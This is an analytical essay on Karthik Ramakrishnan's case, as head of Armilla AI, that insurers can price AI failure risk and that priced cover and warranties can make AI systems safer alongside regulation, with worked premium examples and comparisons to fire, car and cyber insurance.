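# Karthik Ramakrishnan's case that insurance and warranties can price and govern AI risk

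## Who Ramakrishnan is and what he argues

Karthik Ramakrishnan is co-founder and chief executive of Armilla AI, a Toronto company that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sells insurance against their failure. He and his colleagues argue that insurers can measure and price the risk that an AI system will fail, that the price gives companies a reason to run safer systems, and that such insurance can work alongside regulation. The idea draws on how insurance has long worked, since insurers need to know what causes the accidents they pay for and can charge careless customers more or turn them away.

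A premium is the price a customer pays for insurance. At its simplest, it equals the probability of a claim multiplied by the average cost of a claim, plus the insurer's expenses and a margin. A 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim therefore costs $10,000 a year before expenses and margin. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay. Armilla mainly sells liability insurance, which covers legal costs and damages when others claim that the insured harmed them. A retailer with a faulty chatbot may have a claim under such a policy if shoppers sue, but not if the chatbot only drives them away.

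### From building AI to insuring it

Before Armilla, Ramakrishnan spent more than 15 years bringing AI into businesses, according to a conference biography, Advocis' *Karthik Ramakrishnan*. He held leadership posts at the consultancy Deloitte and at Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI applications for corporate clients. He gave his fullest account of how he came to insurance in Drabik's *Insurance for AI?*, an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries who price property and liability risks. He said he built AI applications in several industries between 2017 and 2019 with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Clients kept pointing out that the systems made mistakes. Ramakrishnan took this to be permanent, because the systems are probabilistic and some share of the likely answers they return will be wrong. He expected companies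 to automate their existing processes with them anyway.

He worried that this combination could cause a "domino effect". In his example, an AI system adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim, and the next systems treat $100,000 as the true figure. Long chains are fragile even when each step is reliable. If each of twenty steps is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole chain is error-free only about 82% of the time.

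A single system can also repeat one mistake to everyone who uses it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom*, quotes Ramakrishnan's remark that "one error can cascade" and gives the example of a chatbot that tells dozens of shoppers the wrong return policy before anyone notices. A team of human agents would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. A repeated error exposes an insurer to many claimants at once, rather than to one larger claim as a compounding error does. Lauren Nickerson, a lawyer at the Toronto firm Torys, told Hemmadi that scale is one reason companies face so many class actions over AI.

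Friends in the insurance industry told Ramakrishnan that, if he was right about automation, insurers would have to rethink how they underwrite a company. The company might face the same kinds of loss as before, but the source of the risk would be new, and actuaries would need to adjust their models. Ramakrishnan told Drabik that he had never considered insurance until then, and he concluded that "AI needed insurance".

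He was recalling this in 2025, and he did not date the conversation with his friends. Armilla's early record suggests that the conclusion took some time to become a business. When Armilla AI announced its launch in October 2021, it offered software that ran more than 50 automated tests on a customer's models, for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and bias. The announcement did not mention insuring the models. Dan Adamson was then chief executive and Ramakrishnan chief product officer; Research Money's *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI* lists Rahm Hafiz as the third co-founder. At the launch, Ramakrishnan spoke about people harmed by faulty models: new immigrants disadvantaged in credit decisions by biased data, and single women charged more for home insurance. In later interviews he talks more about the businesses that might have to pay.

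### From tests to policies

In 2023 Armilla joined the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme for new insurance ideas at Lloyd's of London, the market where many insurers share unusual risks. According to Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*, the company designed two products there. One was a performance warranty, which promises to compensate the buyer of an AI product if the product falls short of an agreed level of performance. Armilla launched the warranty that autumn with backing from Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer (Armilla AI, *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™*, 2023). Ramakrishnan was chief executive by then.

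In 2024, Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that insurers at Lloyd's authorise to issue policies for them. Its other product, liability insurance, reached customers in April 2025. *About Armilla* describes the company as the first coverholder to deal only in AI liability. The German insurer Munich Re has sold AI policies since 2018, as Hemmadi notes, so Armilla was not the first company to insure AI.

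The policy covered up to US$15 million when Hemmadi described it in May 2025, and Armilla AI (2026) raised the ceiling to US$25 million per organisation in January 2026. That figure is a policy limit, though the headline could be misread as news of a funding round. The company's own funding is much smaller. BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* put the total at US$7 million in February 2024, and Hemmadi, using the database PitchBook, gave US$5.48 million a year later. Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, the company's home page in November 2026, also gives a limit of US$5 million per model, which matters more to many customers. A business that depends on one chatbot has a fifth of the advertised cover.

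*Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), a teaching case from the Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management at the Ivey business school in Ontario, has students decide whether Ramakrishnan should concentrate on his proven assurance product (independent testing and auditing), invest in the young insurance market, or attempt both. Armilla now describes AI liability as its only focus. It still tests AI systems as part of underwriting, and says it has completed more than 500 evaluations.

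By late 2026 other firms were also offering or planning AI insurance. In September CFC, a London underwriter, added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, after a similar move by the insurer Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In October Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, received US$10 million. It intends to monitor its customers' AI agents (systems that take actions such as placing orders), block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*). In November Cowbell launched a standalone policy for small and medium-sized firms that use agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). These launches support Ramakrishnan's view that a market exists. They also mean that a company that dislikes one insurer's tests may be able to buy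 from another.

### Who designs the cover and who pays the claims

Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs, prices and issues policies for insurers whose capital pays the claims. Customers usually come through a broker. Armilla's underwriters evaluate the customer's AI system, read its documents on how it governs the system, and compare what they find with data on lawsuits, incidents and regulation before setting the terms and issuing the policy. Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex back the policies, and Armilla keeps a share of the premium.

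Chaucer sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder and leads the "binder", the contract through which the insurers delegate their authority (Insurance Journal, 2025). It is also an investor in Armilla.

Ramakrishnan has a direct commercial interest in his argument, because Armilla earns more when more companies decide that AI needs separate insurance, while other firms, the insurers, pay for the failures. The insurers therefore have a reason to restrain an agent that sells too freely. Tom Graham of Chaucer said that his group would refuse systems it judged too prone to breakdown, according to Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), which reprints a Financial Times report.

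### The gap Ramakrishnan sees

Companies already insure against technology risks, mostly through two kinds of policy. Cyber insurance covers events such as break-ins, data leaks and system outages. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers liability for financial loss caused by mistakes in a professional or technology service. Ramakrishnan thinks AI failures fall into a gap between the two kinds of coverage.

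Ramakrishnan's favourite example is a case against Air Canada. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$812.02 because a chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Cyber policies do not necessarily cover such a case, Ramakrishnan told The Insurer TV in an interview summarised by Armilla AI (2024), "because there's no breach event that we're looking at". An E&O policy might cover it, but he said that Armilla's prospective customers struggled to get their insurers to confirm this.

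Insurers call cover "silent" when the wording neither includes nor excludes AI failures, so nobody can be sure of payment until a claim arrives. Affirmative cover names AI failures as something the insurer will pay for. Ramakrishnan used both terms when he introduced the liability policy in Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* (2025), and he warned that silence on AI could repeat the costly early lessons of cyber insurance. The announcement also notes that many large companies have no general errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which leaves it unclear whether the AI tools they build for themselves are covered.

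Even when a policy expressly covers AI, the cover can be small. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that a US$5 million general policy might carry a sublimit (a lower cap for one kind of loss) of US$25,000 for AI, or 0.5 percent of the policy's full limit.

The size of the gap is disputed. Chubb, one of the world's largest insurers, sees no need for a separate class of insurance. Its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* describes AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils" because a chatbot that leaks personal information is still a privacy incident, and wrong advice from a model may still be an E&O loss. The law firm Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, but a poor fit for liability over what an AI system produces. Ramakrishnan acknowledged to Hemmadi that many businesses already have partial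 cover. His complaint is better read as being about unclear wording and low limits than about a total absence of insurance, and Gill's example supports him on that reading.

AI losses are hard to separate from other insured losses, as a product from February 2026 shows. Under the name Vanguard AI, Chaucer sells its own cyber and technology E&O cover alongside Armilla's AI policy. Armilla's policy covers losses caused by a model or agent when no cyber event has occurred. Because some incidents involve both, the partners wrote rules in advance for dividing those claims. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, likewise found that dedicated policies were becoming more common but much of the exposure was still spread across older lines of insurance.

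### Three premises

Taken together, the statements of Ramakrishnan and his colleagues amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Insurers can price the failure of an AI system without a long record of past claims.
2. That price rewards companies for running safer systems.
3. Insurance that works this way complements regulation.

Insurers normally set premiums from years of data on customers' losses, and Ramakrishnan concedes that AI has little such history. He proposes examining the model instead. "We can project out the probability of that model failing", he told The Insurer TV (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). He said his team uses data from hundreds of systems it has deployed or tested to estimate both the chance of failure and the resulting loss for different uses. He was more tentative with the actuaries that year, when he raised with Drabik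 the question of whether anyone could get comfortable predicting how a model will fail, and said that doing so takes a lot of data. The two statements are compatible only if test results can substitute for a history of claims.

Philip Dawson, Armilla's head of distribution, and Griffin Wahl make the claim about incentives most fully in an essay on the company's site, *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (2026). They write that insurance "rewards prevention" when underwriters measure a system's performance and controls and let the results influence price and terms, so a company benefits from investing in governance. Ramakrishnan comes close to this claim when he describes how Armilla feeds a model data unlike anything in its training. He told The Insurer TV that a model that handles such data well is less risky than one that "loses its mind". In the published account of that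 interview, he does not say that the steadier model gets a cheaper policy.

He more often argues that insurance will help adoption. In 2024 he told BetaKit that risk concerns were slowing the use of generative AI in most corporations and that Armilla's warranty would help clear the "compliance bottleneck". A year later he told the Financial Times that insurance could encourage companies that fear a breakdown to adopt AI. This is a different argument from the one about safety, because insurance could increase adoption without reducing the total number of failures. If it halved the failure rate of each chatbot but doubled the number in use, the total would stay the same.

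Dawson and Wahl are also the main source on regulation. They build on work by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, who treat private insurance as an alternative form of governance. Dawson and Wahl argue that insurers are already deciding what evidence of safety a company must show, while lawmakers are still settling the rules. The Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management says in its summary of the teaching case that market solutions "can complement regulation", but this is not a quotation from Ramakrishnan.

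He has discussed the subject at least once, in an interview for The AI-First Business Podcast's *When AI Goes Wrong* (2024). The episode notes list "Top-down regulations vs. bottom-up ethical AI" among the topics but do not record which he favoured. His company, Armilla, based its warranty assessments partly on the requirements of the EU AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, and its liability policy covers defence costs and insurable fines when regulators investigate under that law. Armilla thus treats regulation as a standard to test against and a risk to insure, a more modest relationship than the shared governance that Dawson and Wahl describe.

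## Whether the failure of an AI system can be priced

Ramakrishnan's first premise is that an insurer can price AI failure without years of claims data. The difficulty depends on what the insurer has promised to pay for, and Armilla's two products, the performance warranty and the liability policy, cover different things.

### What triggers payment

VentureBeat reported at the launch of the 2023 warranty that Armilla's reinsurers would refund the buyer's licence fee if a model Armilla had verified fell short of its agreed measures. One early customer, BUDDI AI, which sells software that turns patient records into billing codes, guaranteed over 95% accuracy on more than 70% of a hospital's monthly volume.

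In a sample term sheet from the broker One80 Intermediaries, *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), the buyer was the insured, the limit was one year's cost of the model, and there was no deductible (the part of a loss the customer bears). Before claiming, the buyer had to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem. Armilla now presents the product from the vendor's side. According to its *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, the vendor promises certain results in its contract, and the warranty funds the remedy if the system misses them.

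Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners told Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, that with a typical errors and omissions (E&O) policy, the customer would have to sue the technology provider to reach the cover. He contrasted this with AI cover, under which nobody has to sue.

The liability policy of April 2025 depends on a claim by a third party. At first it also required the AI system to have become worse than the insurer expected, so a single mistake was not enough. Armilla told the Financial Times that the policy could pay if a chatbot that had given correct information 95% of the time came to do so only 85% of the time. "We assess the AI model, get comfortable with its probability of degradation", Ramakrishnan said, and Armilla then compensates if the model degrades (Armilla AI).

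Other insurers use similar thresholds. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic gave The Royal Gazette the example of a fraud detector that must catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, and said that Munich Re's older policies work the same way.

### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case that Ramakrishnan likes to cite, is a poor fit for the 2025 trigger. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the airline's chatbot told the passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he had 90 days from the ticket's issue to apply for the bereavement fare, but a page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

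Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The tribunal's decision doesn't show whether it had. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal did not need an accuracy rate because it was ruling on one answer to one customer. If the chatbot's accuracy had stayed at 95% since its first day, the airline would still have been liable, but the policy would not have covered its loss.

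An average can also hide the kind of error that worries Ramakrishnan most, a single mistake repeated to everyone. Suppose that one question in a hundred is about bereavement fares and the chatbot starts to get all of them wrong. Its overall accuracy drops only from 95% to about 94%, still well above 85%. Armilla seems to have known about this problem. A month before the launch, it warned in *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025) that a model "may perform as intended" and still cause losses.

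The broader policy of January 2026 appears to be easier to trigger. Armilla AI says the policy's cover for model error extends to financial loss from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". (A hallucination is false output presented as fact, and drift is a loss of accuracy over time.) If "or" has its ordinary meaning here, a hallucination is now enough without any measured decline.

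The performance test still appears, however, in one example on Armilla AI's home page in November 2026. A procurement agent has an order-accuracy "Model Metric", and the policy responds once the agent falls below that figure and places orders with the wrong suppliers. In another example, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that does not exist, and the insurance pays the class-action settlement above the deductible, with no accuracy score involved. Armilla AI adds that coverage depends on the wording of the policy issued. Some customers probably now have cover for a single error, while others still have to show a shortfall. Air Canada would have a better case under the newer description, although C$812 might well fall below its deductible.

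The wider trigger, under which an ordinary wrong answer can lead to a payment, is better for customers but harder to price. The insurer needed to know how likely a chatbot's accuracy was to fall from 95% to 85% under the 2025 trigger. With the wider one, it also needs to know how often the 5% of answers that are usually wrong lead to legal claims.

### How Armilla arrives at a price

Ramakrishnan uses stress tests on unfamiliar data in place of a claims history, together with his team's results from other systems. He considers robustness to such data the most important thing to test, and says that established insurers rely more on rules of thumb (Armilla AI). A February 2026 report on AI risk by Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re describes one approach in which each model is priced individually, based on its industry, use, version and any underlying foundation model (Carrier Management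 (2026)). A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products.

Ramakrishnan's colleague Dawson (2026) gives the fullest account of the pricing in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*. Dawson writes that underwriters reconstruct "loss scenarios". They identify a specific way the system can fail, the conditions that would cause the failure and the losses that would follow, then estimate the probability and severity. Dawson argues that these estimates must be based on evidence of how the system behaves in use, not on a benchmark score, a governance policy or the history of litigation, which mostly concerns older and less autonomous systems. This standard is stricter than Ramakrishnan's, since a stress test before the sale does not show how the system behaves in use.

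A scenario for a liability policy needs at least four numbers: how often people use the system, how often it errs, what share of errors lead to a claim, and what the average claim costs. For example, a hypothetical chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year and makes an error in 2% of them. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $5,000, the insurer should expect two claims a year and a loss of $10,000. If one error in 200 leads to a claim, it should expect ten claims and a loss of $50,000.

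Armilla's tests could measure the 2% quite well. They are much less useful for predicting how many wronged customers will go to a lawyer, and in this example that number changes the price fivefold. A warranty largely avoids the problem because it pays out when the system misses the agreed measure, and the refund is capped. Ramakrishnan's claim to price without a claims history is therefore more convincing for warranties, which Armilla began with, than for the insurance it now concentrates on.

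### A worked example

The customers and probabilities in this example are invented. A company pays $200,000 a year for an AI system and buys a warranty that refunds the whole sum if the system misses its agreed measure. Armilla tests the system and estimates a 4% chance that it will miss the measure in the coming year. The expected loss is 4% of $200,000, or $8,000. If the insurer plans to use 60% of its premiums for claims and the rest for expenses and profit, it divides $8,000 by 0.6 and charges about $13,300. For a steadier system with a 1% chance of missing the measure, the expected loss is $2,000 and the premium is about $3,300.

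One80 Intermediaries quoted actual prices of 3% to 5% of the model's subscription, which would be $6,000 to $10,000 here. If 60% of the price again goes to claims, those prices imply a 1.8% to 3% chance of a full refund. The assessment fee was another $10,000 to $20,000, so testing could cost more than a year's cover, although customers of the same model did not each have to pay the fee.

An insurer that relied on claims alone would need a long time to tell a 4% risk from a 1% risk. The chance that 25 customers all get through a year without a breach is about 36% if each has a 4% risk, and about 78% if each has a 1% risk. A clean first year is therefore weak evidence for either price, and pricing depends heavily on the tests.

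If the insurer sells 100 of these warranties at the 4% price, it collects about $1.33 million. If the systems fail independently of one another, about four customers will claim in an average year, at a cost of $800,000, and the chance of more than ten claims is only about 0.2%. If all 100 systems depend on one model and can fail only because of a fault in that model, the average yearly loss is still $800,000, but the insurer pays nothing in 96% of years and owes $20 million, fifteen times its premiums, in the other 4%.

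### The missing claims record

Ramakrishnan's critics and his colleagues agree that there is little data for pricing AI failures. Sue Turner of the consultancy AI Governance Limited, who has sat on an insurance company's board, told a panel that insurers have limited capital and cannot confidently cover a risk when they cannot estimate its probability and severity. Buckley (2026) summarised the panel for the trade association techUK in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation*. Insurers have centuries of records on fires and floods, but some AI failures, such as systematic discrimination by an algorithm, have no precedent on which to base a price.

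The record is even thinner for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring them, relies on assumed scenarios because no systematic claims history exists. It uses losses from cyberattacks and software failures to check the size of its assumed losses, but not to estimate how often agents will fail.

The size of a typical loss is also in dispute. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses from C$812 for Air Canada to US$1.5 billion for a copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic, and concludes that with no stable average "the premium is a guess". The list overstates the difficulty for Armilla. The report counts all these losses as cases of a system confidently generating false content, but the Anthropic settlement was over pirated books,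 and a US$25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, also listed, was a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes. Armilla's policy limit also caps its payout at US$5 million per model. Within that limit, a claim could still be for a thousand dollars or for millions.

Armilla replies that technical evaluation can largely substitute for the claims history that insurers use elsewhere. In written answers after the techUK panel, the company said that such evaluations were a core input to its decisions. It also said it had refused cover where a customer's controls were immature and the use presented risks it could not confidently assess. Refusing such cases is prudent, but it limits the premise that AI failure can be priced to the failures Armilla feels able to assess.

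Armilla has an advantage over insurers that never look at the system. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market in which most answers rested on opinion, because insurers often did not know whether or how their customers used AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites figures showing that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers' AI risk management was adequate, while only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. An insurer that tests the system is less likely to overestimate how well its customers manage AI risk.

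Armilla's launch announcements and product pages do not show whether its tests predict claims. They give policy limits, testimonials and a count of evaluations, but not the number of claims, the amount paid or the loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes on claims). Readers therefore cannot use them to check whether the systems that Armilla rated as riskier later cost more in claims.

### Systems that change after the test

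A test shows how a system performs on the day it is tested. Turner's example on the panel was Zillow, the American property company, whose house-pricing algorithm worked in testing and then lost US$300 million when it encountered conditions outside its training data. (Much of that loss was Zillow's own, so liability insurance would not have covered it.) Rapid development adds to the difficulty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of task agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held, customers could be giving agents tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as at the start.

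Armilla has dealt with changes to the model and its data partly by excluding them from cover. The sample warranty did not apply if the vendor modified the model in a way that changed its performance, or if the buyer used data that was incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla had tested. Such exclusions make the price more reliable by leaving some of the risk with the buyer, but they can be hard to apply when the vendor constantly updates the product. Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, advise companies to state in the warranty whether retraining the model resets the cover.

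The liability policy covers more. In one of Armilla's examples, it pays after a shift in a lender's input data causes a loan model to misclassify applicants. To price this coverage, Armilla has to predict how the data will change as well as how the model will behave. Testing on unfamiliar data helps if that data resembles what the model later receives. For this reason, the panel in the techUK answers listed continuous monitoring among the things insurers still need from companies that test AI.

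### Deciding what caused a loss

Turner also asked who is liable when an AI system in a hospital harms a patient. The hospital, the software vendor, the data supplier or the clinician who followed the system's recommendation could be liable. If the model keeps learning, someone also has to establish which version caused the harm. An insurer has to predict how courts will divide the blame in order to estimate its share of the damages.

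Armilla's partial answer is Vanguard AI's rules for dividing claims, which Araullo (2026) outlined in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The rules determine which policy pays, but not whether the hospital or the vendor was at fault.

Another issue is who decides whether the AI caused the loss. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises companies to ask whether their policy defines "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim arrives. The same question applies to Armilla's own 2025 policy, which the Financial Times described as paying if the insurer judged that the system had fallen below expectations. A written metric, measured from records that neither side can alter, would leave less room for dispute.

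### Many customers, one model

The largest difficulty, shown in the second half of the worked example, is correlated losses, which have a shared cause and hit many policyholders at once. Turner warned that an insurer may cover several companies without knowing that they all use the same AI system, and that a few developers supply the foundation models for a great many products. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

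Armilla does not dispute this. Its chief technology officer, Baiju Devani, said at the launch of the joint report that the challenge is "not whether AI will create systemic risk events, but when", and whether underwriting can keep pace (Lockton Re (2026)). The report recommends that underwriters measure how much of their whole portfolio depends on the same models.

An insurer can use such a count to measure its exposure, but the count does not make that exposure cheap to cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) tests the failure of a shared foundation model against the usual criteria for an insurable risk. The timing is random enough, and developers' published incident reports give some idea of the probability. But the losses are not at all independent, and a premium large enough to cover the maximum loss would be more than any customer would pay. In the worked example, that premium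 would be $200,000 per customer, the same as the refund.

An insurer would hold capital against the bad year and charge customers for the use of it, rather than collect the whole sum in advance. If the insurer sets aside $20 million and investors want a 10% return, the capital costs $2 million a year, or $20,000 per customer. That is more than the $13,300 premium, which was correct only for systems that fail independently.

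Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two extremes, because companies add their own instructions and safeguards to a shared model and use it for different tasks. These differences give the insurer only limited protection. Suppose that three percentage points of the 4% risk come from each customer's own system and one point comes from the shared model. In most years about three customers claim, and the portfolio looks healthy. But each year there is still a 1% chance that the shared model fails and causes a $20 million loss, and the insurer could not detect that risk from the claims made in good years.

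The insurers behind Armilla also have other business, and they could probably absorb a $20 million loss unconnected with storms or shipwrecks. Absorbing such losses becomes harder as the market grows. If 10,000 such customers relied on one model, the same fault would cost $2 billion, which is why CSIS wants a government backstop for the largest losses. Armilla's limit of US$5 million per model does not solve the problem, since it appears to apply within each customer's policy and not across all of them. The insurers could cap the number of customers they accept on any one foundation model, but there are so few developers that they would soon be turning away companies whose own systems had passed every test.

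## Whether a price on failure makes AI systems safer

An insurer can price AI failures correctly without preventing any of them. Ramakrishnan's second premise holds only if the company that sells or runs the system responds to the price or to the conditions of coverage.

In a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain why insurers would want that response. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every loss that doesn't happen. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, cut premiums and take customers from its rivals.

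Suppose a company wants to insure an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The insurer can offer a lower premium if the agent does well in tests, and leave the company to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost. The insurer can also require a safeguard, such as human approval of any payment above $10,000. It can monitor the agent's payments during the year and raise the premium at renewal if errors increase. Or it can refuse to insure the agent. Of these measures, only the discount and the increase at renewal depend on an accurate price for each customer.

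Armilla says it uses evidence of safety to set both terms and prices. Dawson and Wahl write that the company uses third-party assurance directly in its underwriting, including evidence that a customer follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. They do not say how much a good result lowers the premium. Dawson also accepts that good management does not guarantee a good model.

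Armilla has also refused some applicants, but it said in written answers after the techUK panel that a refusal need not be final. It often refers the applicant to partners who offer advice, compliance software or legal support (Buckley). A company that needs insurance to win a contract has a strong reason to do the work required to qualify. Armilla did not say how many applicants it had refused or how many returned with safer systems.

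Ramakrishnan's own claim is less specific. When the liability policy launched, he called the partnership with Chaucer a milestone in "our mission to make AI safer for everyone" (Chaucer (2025)). He credited Armilla's methods for finding and reducing weaknesses in AI systems and did not mention the premium.

### What a lower premium is worth

In the earlier warranty example, a system with a 4% chance of failure cost about $13,300 a year to insure and one with a 1% chance about $3,300. A vendor that pays the premium therefore saves $10,000 a year by cutting the chance of failure from 4% to 1%. If the safety work costs $6,000 a year, the saving justifies it. If the work costs $40,000, the vendor will do it only if the more reliable system also brings in at least $30,000 of extra profit from new customers. Those customers would then be the main incentive, although the insurer's test might have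 helped persuade them to buy.

A vendor with many customers saves more from the same work. If it pays for twenty such warranties on one model, it saves $200,000. But if the buyers pay for the warranties, as in One80's sample terms, they get the saving, and the vendor benefits only by charging more or selling more. One80's actual prices also leave less to save. On a $200,000 system, the cheapest and most expensive warranties differed by only $4,000, less than half of the lowest assessment fee.

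Insurance can also weaken an existing incentive through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Without insurance, a vendor that has promised the refund expects to lose $8,000 a year on the weaker system and $2,000 on the steadier one, so it expects to save $6,000 a year by improving. If an insurer cannot tell the systems apart and charges about $8,300 for either, the insured vendor saves nothing by improving. If premiums accurately reflect each system's risk, the vendor saves $10,000 by improving, because the insurer's allowance for expenses and profit grows with the risk.

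Deductibles and the prospect of losing customers restore some of the lost incentive. But CSIS argues that insurers cannot price moral hazard in AI because they do not know which models their policyholders run or whether the controls policyholders claim to have exist. Armilla's tests provide some of this information when the policy begins, but they do not stop a policyholder from becoming careless later unless Armilla keeps monitoring.

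### Fire insurance

Advocates of AI insurance often point to older industries in which insurers helped reduce accidents. Dawson's examples are Underwriters Laboratories and FM Global. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers, gave buyers a sign that an electrical product met recognised safety expectations. FM Global, a property insurer owned by its policyholders, combines insurance with engineering, loss prevention and certification.

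Rajiv Dattani, who founded Armilla's rival, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with Rune Kvist, cites an earlier example, Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer in Philadelphia. According to The Pedowitz Group's *Can you actually put a price on the risk of a machine that thinks*, Dattani says Franklin's company checked building materials and the spacing of trees long before formal building codes covered them. AIUC combines insurance, standards and audits, an approach Dattani and Kvist discussed on The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*.

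Public authorities also contributed much to fire safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that the insurance industry developed many of the standards in building fire codes, which builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted. State and local governments typically adopt a version of privately written model codes, and those rules bind owners whether or not they have insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue say that many local codes are lenient, partly because of pressure from the construction industry, and that insurers encourage owners to exceed them by offering discounts for smoke detectors and sprinklers.

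This history is good evidence that insurers will pay for tests and standards. It is weaker evidence that discounts on individual policies made buildings safer, because the codes and inspections were changing buildings too.

Dawson acknowledges that AI is "more dynamic, contextual, and probabilistic" than electrical equipment, but thinks the market logic still holds. The difference matters for testing because a manufacturer can sell the same approved kettle for years, while a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot a week after its assessment.

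Insurers also have an unusual reason to invest in fire prevention. Trout (2026), a research fellow at AIUC, notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a fire-resistant house protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains more from the fireproofing than the owner does. But a retailer that improves its chatbot does little to protect other retailers. They might all benefit from a better foundation model, but its developer may not be the insurer's customer.

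Dawson's and Dattani's examples also both involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. FM Global is one, and Franklin's company was another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers succeeding as private regulators involve mutuals, whose owners benefit directly from one another's safety. Armilla is not a mutual, but it does specialise, and Trout reports that even sceptics think specialised insurers can reduce losses effectively.

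### Car insurance

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, its ratings are often stricter than those of the federal road safety agency. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout says the insurers' efforts contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Governments also helped by requiring seat belts, licensing drivers and improving roads.

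One date in Dattani's version of this history is doubtful. The Pedowitz Group reports him as saying that the insurer Progressive gave a 20% discount for seat belts and airbags in the 1950s, but carmakers did not sell cars with airbags until the 1970s.

Nearly every American state also requires drivers to carry liability insurance, which makes it harder for a dangerous driver to avoid a high premium by going uninsured. But compulsory cover does not make people drive carefully. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from the spread of car insurance.

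Monitoring seems to work better. In another study that Trout cites, by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and those who accepted became 30% safer still. This is probably the best support for Dawson and Wahl's claim in the history of car insurance, because the discount depended on the driving that the insurer observed. It suggests that Armilla would have more influence if it measured a system throughout the policy and adjusted the price according to the results.

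AI failures are harder to observe than car crashes. Schwarcz and Wolff, two critics of AI insurance, accept in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers may be able to model accidents involving self-driving cars. They are much less hopeful about chatbots that give bad advice or agents that transfer money incorrectly, because companies can often keep such incidents private. Crash ratings are also public, so a carmaker with a poor score can lose sales regardless of who insures its buyers. An underwriting assessment is normally known only to the insurer and the customer.

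### Cyber insurance

Ramakrishnan himself compares AI insurance to cyber insurance. In Armilla AI's launch announcement, he warned about the costly early lessons of cyber insurance, but his concern was uncertain cover, not safety. Cyber insurance has since recovered well as a business. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham describe it as a thriving market worth $16.5 billion in the United States alone, and they expect explicit AI cover to develop similarly.

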